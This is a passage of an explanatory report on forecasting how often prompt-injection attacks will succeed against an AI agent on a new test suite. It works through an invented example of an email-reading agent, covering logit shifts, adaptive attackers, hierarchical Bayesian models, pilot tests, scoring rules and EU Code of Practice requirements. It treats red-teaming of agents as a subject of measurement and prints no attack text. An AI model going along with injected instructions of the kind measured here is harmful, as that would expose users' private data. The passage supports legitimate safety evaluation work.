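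| Latent traits | Older models' results on its items | Results on some linked items | Random scores (Desai and colleagues); stronger models (Ruan and colleagues) |
| Task demands | The text of its tasks | Results on many varied, rated tasks | Whole tasks and benchmarks, for capability only |
| Cheap proxy | Older models' rates under the expensive attack | Its rate on the cheap test | Nothing: correlations only |
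| Similar behaviour | Older models' rates | Its answers to shared probes | Random models, on the same suite |

If nobody has run a suite on any model, a forecaster can predict scores only from the description of its tasks, and none of the studies here reports a test of that method on attacks. If the suite has been run on a dozen older models, the forecaster can fit a line or a latent-trait model and at least check whether those models' scores follow it.

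The last column matters as much as the others, because random splits make a method look better than it will be in use. In Helm and colleagues' experiment, the random draw usually puts models from the same developer in both the known group and the group to be predicted. If a developer has four of the 79 models and one of them is to be predicted, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other three is among the 50 known models. The method may then succeed by recognising the developer, which it could not do for a new company's first model.

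A forecast can be much less precise when the developer has no earlier models. Suppose that developers' average attack-success rates differ with a standard deviation of 2 logits, and that models from one developer vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1 logit. A forecast based on three earlier models from the same developer has a typical error of $\sqrt{1 + 1/3}$, or about 1.15 logits. Without earlier models, the forecast must rely on the average across developers, and the typical error rises to $\sqrt{4 + 1}$, or about 2.24 logits. For a forecast of 5%, one typical error either way gives a range of 1.6% to 14% with the three earlier models and 0.6% to 33% without them.

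Random splits overstate the accuracy of forecasts across suites in the same way. When Desai and colleagues hid 20% of the scores, the other 80% still included results for every model on both benchmarks. Their test therefore shows how well a trait fills gaps in a table, not how well it would predict a benchmark on which the new model has no results. The version with separate traits would have no data for that prediction. Random splits also inflated the near-perfect scores of Fomin's attack detectors, which dropped when he left out whole datasets. Sakib and colleagues did leave out whole suites, but all four belonged to a single benchmark, AgentDojo.

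A strict test would forecast how one developer's models score on one target suite. The forecaster would fit the method without any of that developer's models and, if the method is meant to work without results from the target suite, without those results too. The forecasts should beat two simple guesses: that the attack-success rate will match the rate on the source suite, and that it will equal the average for older models on the target suite, where such results exist. Desai and colleagues have published the individual scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which is enough to run this test for chatbots. Their data contain no agents, so anyone forecasting prompt-injection results would have to collect a comparable set first.

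## How is a forecast across suites put together and checked?

Most forecasters lack the large panels that most of these methods need. They can still build a forecast by hand from a source rate and a handful of older models, and doing so shows where the uncertainty comes from.

Suppose a company wants to let an agent running on Larch, an invented model, read its customers' email. On a source suite of 1,000 web pages, with one attempt on each, 10 attacks on Larch succeeded, a rate of 1%. An outside firm will test the agent on a target suite of 2,000 emails, and the company wants to know in advance how likely it is that the success rate there will be below 5%.

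### Fixing the target

The forecaster first defines the rate being predicted by writing down the version of the target suite, the judge, the attempt budget, the safeguards and the threshold. Otherwise, if the rate turns out to be 4% with one attempt and 9% with ten, the forecaster can pick whichever figure is closer to the forecast. These details also affect comparisons between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods.

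For Larch, the company specifies the current version of the suite, one attempt per email, a program that checks whether private data left the mailbox, the same safeguards as in the source test, and a threshold of 5%.

### From past shifts to a range

Next, the forecaster collects older models that ran on both suites under these conditions. The forecaster should set the rule for including models before looking at their results, since dropping models with unusual shifts would make the spread look too small. In this invented example, eight models qualify. Their shifts from source to target, in logits, are −0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.1, 2.7 and 3.4. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.2.

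Larch's source rate of 1% has a logit of −4.60, so the middle of the forecast is

$$-4.60 + 1.50 = -3.10$$

which is a rate of 4.3%. If the shifts follow a bell curve, 90% of them fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. That gives a range from −5.07 to −1.12, or 0.6% to 25%. The 5% threshold has a logit of −2.94, just 0.13 standard deviations above the middle, so the chance of a rate below 5% is about 55%. Larch's source rate is a fifth of the company's limit, yet the chance of meeting that limit on the target is little better than even.

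If no attack succeeded against an older model on one of the suites, the shift for that model can't be calculated, because the logit of zero is minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. The measured shift then depends on the number of attempts, since zero successes in 100 attempts gives a logit of −5.3 and zero in 1,000 gives −7.6. If several older models scored zero, the forecaster should model the counts directly, as hierarchical models do.

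#### Widening the range

The range of 0.6% to 25% is too narrow, because it treats Larch's source rate and the average shift as exactly known. With $n$ past pairs, a standard deviation of $s$ among their shifts, and $x$ successes in the source test, a better standard deviation for the forecast is approximately

$$\sqrt{s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)+\frac{1}{x}} = \sqrt{1.44 \times 1.125 + 0.10} = 1.31$$

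The $1/n$ term accounts for error in the average shift, and the $1/x$ term for sampling error in a low source rate. The spread of 1.2 is estimated from eight models, so the multiplier also rises from 1.645 to 1.895, the Student's t value for eight observations. The 90% interval becomes 0.4% to 35%. The chance of a rate below 5% barely changes, at 54%, because the threshold is close to the middle of the forecast.

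This calculation assumes that the older models' tests were large enough to have little sampling error. If they were small, the 1.2 already includes sampling error, and adding Larch's sampling error would partly count the same noise twice.

With only three past pairs and the same mean and spread, the interval would run from 0.07% to 74%, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. The published system cards contain just three comparable successions.

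### When the past relation fails

All eight older models faced fixed attacks, so their past shifts contain no information about adaptive ones. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the outside firm will use an adaptive attacker. It then needs a separate forecast for that case. Retests of published defences mostly found attack-success rates in the tens of percent, so the company settles on a median of 50% with a standard deviation of 1 logit, which gives a 90% interval of 16% to 84%.

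The chance of a rate below 5% is now a weighted average of the two cases:

$$0.8 \times 0.54 + 0.2 \times 0.002 = 0.43$$

The table shows how each step changes the forecast. (From the second row on, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 stands in for the fixed-attack forecast, since it has almost the same 90% interval.)

| Forecast for Larch | Median | 90% interval | Below 5% | Above 25% |
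|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past shifts only | 4.3% | 0.6–25% | 55% | 5% |
| Widened for sampling error and few pairs | 4.3% | 0.4–35% | 54% | 9% |
| With a 20% chance of an adaptive attacker | 6.8% | 0.5–68% | 43% | 25% |

The median rises only from 4.3% to 6.8%, but the chance of a rate above 25% nearly triples. Reporting only the median would hide most of the change. Widening the original bell curve instead would also make very low rates more likely, and an adaptive attacker gives no reason to expect those.

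The 20% is a judgement, because the retests help to estimate what happens if an attacker adapts, but not how likely this firm is to use an adaptive attacker. The company can check how much the answer depends on this figure. Raising it by ten percentage points lowers the chance of an attack-success rate below 5% by about five points.

### Thirty scenarios from the target

Before paying for the full test, the company asks the firm to run a pilot on 30 of the 2,000 emails, chosen at random. The firm uses the same attacker that it would use on the rest, and no attack succeeds.

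This result is weak evidence by itself, since the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10%, but it is much more informative when combined with the forecast. Bayes' rule multiplies the forecast probability of each possible rate $p$ by the chance that such a rate would produce 30 failures, $(1-p)^{30}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. That chance is 74% for a rate of 1%, 21% for 5% and about 0.02% for 25%. The updated forecast therefore gives high rates almost no probability and low rates more than they had before.

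| After 30 failures | Median | 90% interval | Below 5% | Above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with the firm's own attacker | 1.3% | 0.2–6% | 93% | under 0.1% |
| Pilot with the old fixed attacks | 1.8% | 0.2–66% | 74% | 17% |

In the first row, the probability that the firm has a capable adaptive attacker falls from 20% to 0.2%, because such an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. In the second row, the company ran the 30 emails itself with the old attacks. That pilot gives evidence about the emails but not about the firm's attacker, so the probability stays at 20%. The two pilots have identical results and cost about the same, but the second leaves a 17% chance of a rate above 25%.

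The company could have spent its money on 1,000 more runs of the source suite instead. If 10 of the added attacks succeeded, the source rate would stay at 1% with less sampling error, and the top of the widened interval would fall from 35.2% to 34.4%. Even an unlimited number of source runs would lower it only to 33.5%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the shift between suites, and more source runs can't reduce that part.

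A pilot can also turn out worse than this one. The forecast had given only a 27% chance that all 30 attacks would fail, so the company should have expected at least one to succeed. The update holds only if the sample is random. If the company chose the 30 simplest emails because they were quick to set up, $(1-p)^{30}$ would be the wrong multiplier.

### The same forecast as a hierarchical model

A hierarchical Bayesian model carries out these steps in a single calculation. If $x_{m,s}$ is the number of successful attacks on model $m$ in $n_{m,s}$ attempts on suite $s$, one version is

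$$x_{m,s} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{m,s},\, p_{m,s})$$

$$\text{logit}(p_{m,\text{target}}) = \text{logit}(p_{m,\text{source}}) + \delta_m$$

$$\delta_m \sim N(\mu_d,\, \sigma^2), \qquad \mu_d \sim N(\mu,\, \tau^2)$$

The first line describes sampling error. The second adds the model's own shift, $\delta_m$. In the third, shifts vary around an average for each developer $d$, and those averages vary around an overall average $\mu$. The forecaster also supplies priors for $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\tau$, which describe how plausible each value was before the data came in. Software then finds the combinations of values that fit the counts and produces a distribution for Larch's target rate. Models with no successes need no special correction, and the pilot enters as 0 successes in 30 attempts.

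The main benefit is partial pooling, in which each developer's estimate borrows from the others. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.9, which together make up the overall spread of 1.2. Larch's developer has two older models, whose average shift was only 0.5. Using that alone would put too much trust in two models, and using the overall 1.5 would ignore them. The hierarchical model weights the developer's own average by

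$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_d} = \frac{0.64}{0.64+0.405} = 0.61$$

where $n_d$ is the developer's number of older models. The pooled shift is 0.9, and the median forecast for Larch falls from 4.3% to 2.4%. With ten older models the weight would be 0.89.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built software for statistical models of this kind. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe it in *HiBayES* and argue that the usual methods ignore the layers in test data, where repeated runs are grouped within questions and questions within subjects. They say partial pooling keeps estimates stable even when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points.

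They also object to safety thresholds based on a single measured figure. With a threshold of 25%, hardly anyone would consider a score of 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous, so they argue for decision rules based on probabilities. Larch's company could require a 90% chance that the rate is below 5%. The agent would pass after the pilot with the company's own attacker (93%) and fail after the pilot with the old attacks (74%), although the median is under 2% in both.

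A later comparison supports the approach. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty, including a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole groups of tasks at random. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. The code for the comparison is part of the HiBayES package, so the comparison may not be independent.

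The priors are the most obvious weakness. If only two or three developers have older models on both suites, the data contain little information about $\tau$, and the top of the forecast range depends heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues list the choice of prior among the decisions users have to make. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a rival package, uses methods without priors but acknowledges that Bayesian methods are more principled for small samples. A forecaster can run the model with two or three reasonable priors and report how much the interval changes.

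The same calculation can include the judge's errors. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a framework that assesses a judge's reliability and answers the main research question at the same time. However it is structured, the forecast still depends on Larch's shift resembling a draw from the same distribution as the older shifts. The forecaster also still has to get the probability of an adaptive attacker from outside the data.

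### Scoring the forecast

Once the firm has run the full suite, the company can score the forecast. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both:

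$$\text{Brier} = (f-o)^2 \qquad \text{Log} = -\ln(\text{probability given to the outcome})$$

Here are the scores for three forecasts that Larch's rate would be below 5%. The first forecaster assumed that Larch's rate would be the same as the source rate.

| Forecast | Brier if below 5% | Brier if not | Log if below 5% | Log if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
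| 43% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and a forecast of 100% that turns out wrong scores infinity. The log score is therefore the better choice when a false assurance of safety would be harmful.

Both scores reward honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is $q$ but reports $f$, the expected Brier score is

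$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2$$

The derivative of the expected score with respect to $f$ is $2(f-q)$, which is zero only when $f = q$, so reporting anything other than the true belief makes the expected score worse.

One result can't show which forecaster is best. If Larch's rate turns out to be 3%, the careless forecast of 95% scores best. Judging forecasters takes many forecasts, and these should not all depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who guesses the winner of an election and bases every other answer on that guess. Half the time this would produce an excellent total score. Forecasts for 20 models on a single suite have the same problem, because one change of attacker could make all 20 wrong.

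Forecasters usually check ranges by their coverage, the share of results that fall inside. A forecaster's 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the results. The company can check coverage before Larch's result arrives by leaving out each of the eight older models in turn and forecasting its shift from the other seven. Seven of the eight shifts fall within their 90% intervals, and the largest, 3.4, falls just outside.

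That is about right, but eight is a small number. A forecaster whose intervals cover 90% of results in the long run will miss three or more times in ten forecasts 7% of the time, and one whose intervals cover only 70% will miss at most once 15% of the time. The width of the intervals also matters, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the result.

### How well people and models have forecast

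Nearly all published forecasts with scores concern capability, not safety. The closest exception is EVALCAST, a dataset from *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025). Each record contains a description of a benchmark and its set-up, without names or results, and the score that a published paper reports for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The forecaster sees only the description.

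On 63 safety records, GPT-5's forecasts missed by an average of 15.8 points on a 0–100 scale. Their correlation with the true scores was 0.74, so they roughly identified which benchmarks would produce high scores. But an average error of 15.8 points is too large to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%. The results also don't break down the safety category further, so they don't show how well GPT-5 forecasts attack-success rates in particular.

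People may not forecast any better. In a pilot study, seven doctoral students each forecast 20 accuracy scores from the same descriptions. Their forecasts were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for guessing the overall mean every time. GPT-5 did better than the students.

Such forecasts can look better than they are if the model finds or remembers the published results. With GPT-5's built-in web search, about 70% of the papers containing the answers became identifiable, so Park and colleagues switched to a search tool that excluded them. They also forecast 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed those papers. The average error with search was 14.1 points, which suggests that memory of published results doesn't explain most of the accuracy.

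#### Forecasts of capability

*OWE-Bench* (2026) is closer in structure to a forecast across suites, although it tests engineering work. After each run, the model that did the work read the task instructions and the run's log, then forecast its scores on development cases and on hidden test cases. Every model overestimated its hidden scores on average, by 13 to 40 points. Where the hidden cases differed from the development cases by design, the models expected only 27% of the gap between the two scores. Larch's company would make a similar mistake if it expected the source rate to rise by much less than the past shifts imply.

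Language models also forecast imprecisely how much a change will matter. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 ideas would change the score of a machine-learning system. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49. The slope of predicted changes against actual ones was 0.61, and the researchers conclude that the models underestimate large changes.

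Users of these forecasts should not enlarge them to compensate, because any forecaster with imperfect information should predict changes that vary less than the real ones. The slope of actual change against predicted change is R² divided by the first slope, $0.49/0.61 = 0.80$ for Opus 5.5. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too large. The same calculation gives values below 1 for the other four models.

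People have a mixed record at forecasting benchmark scores. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes a contest in which professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best scores on several benchmarks. For MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU, three of the four results in the first two years fell far outside the forecast. The contest's one adversarial benchmark measured the accuracy of image classifiers under attack. For 2022, the forecasters expected 70.4% on it and the best result was 66.6%. That was inside their 90% interval, and it was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress fell short of the forecast.

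Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports better forecasts from 421 people, mostly early in their careers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they forecast 62% and the result was 82%. Some had expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on a dangerous skill. Forecasts of published attack-success rates also depend on what developers choose to publish.

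The same people did worse on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but people who forecast benchmark scores accurately may not forecast judgements about risk as well.

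### From test results to deployment

Regulators also have to judge untested settings from tests of a system. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most powerful models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models, not the products built on them. But it asks developers to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, because both can change how well safeguards work. A forecast based on tests of a bare model therefore needs to account explicitly for the product.

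The Code also affects the choice of attacker. One of its appendices, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires tests to match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. If capable people are likely to attack Larch's agent, a static suite alone would not meet that standard, and the company could not treat the adaptive case as a remote possibility.

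A different provision relies on benchmark results carrying over. Independent outside evaluators must assess a model unless the developer can't find any or has shown that the model is as safe as one that already complies. According to a wiki page titled *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that comparison rests partly on similar benchmark performance. Similar scores on one suite are weak evidence that one model is as safe as another. In Cisco's tests, the models with the lowest and highest multi-turn attack-success rates had almost the same single-turn rate. The comparison would be more reliable if it used several suites with different attackers.

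The Code's only forecasting requirement is that developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give a time range or a probability distribution, and they must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. This requirement concerns dates, but a forecast of an attack-success rate could follow the same format.

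Developers can also make the argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For Larch's agent, the pilot supports only claims about the target suite. Claiming that fewer than 5% of attacks will succeed in real use would also need a separate argument that real emails and attackers resemble those in the suite.

The Code requires developers to keep monitoring their models after release and to take serious incidents into account. Monitoring can show that a forecast was badly wrong, but it may not produce an attack-success rate to score the forecast against, because real attackers don't report their failed attempts and some successful attacks go unnoticed.
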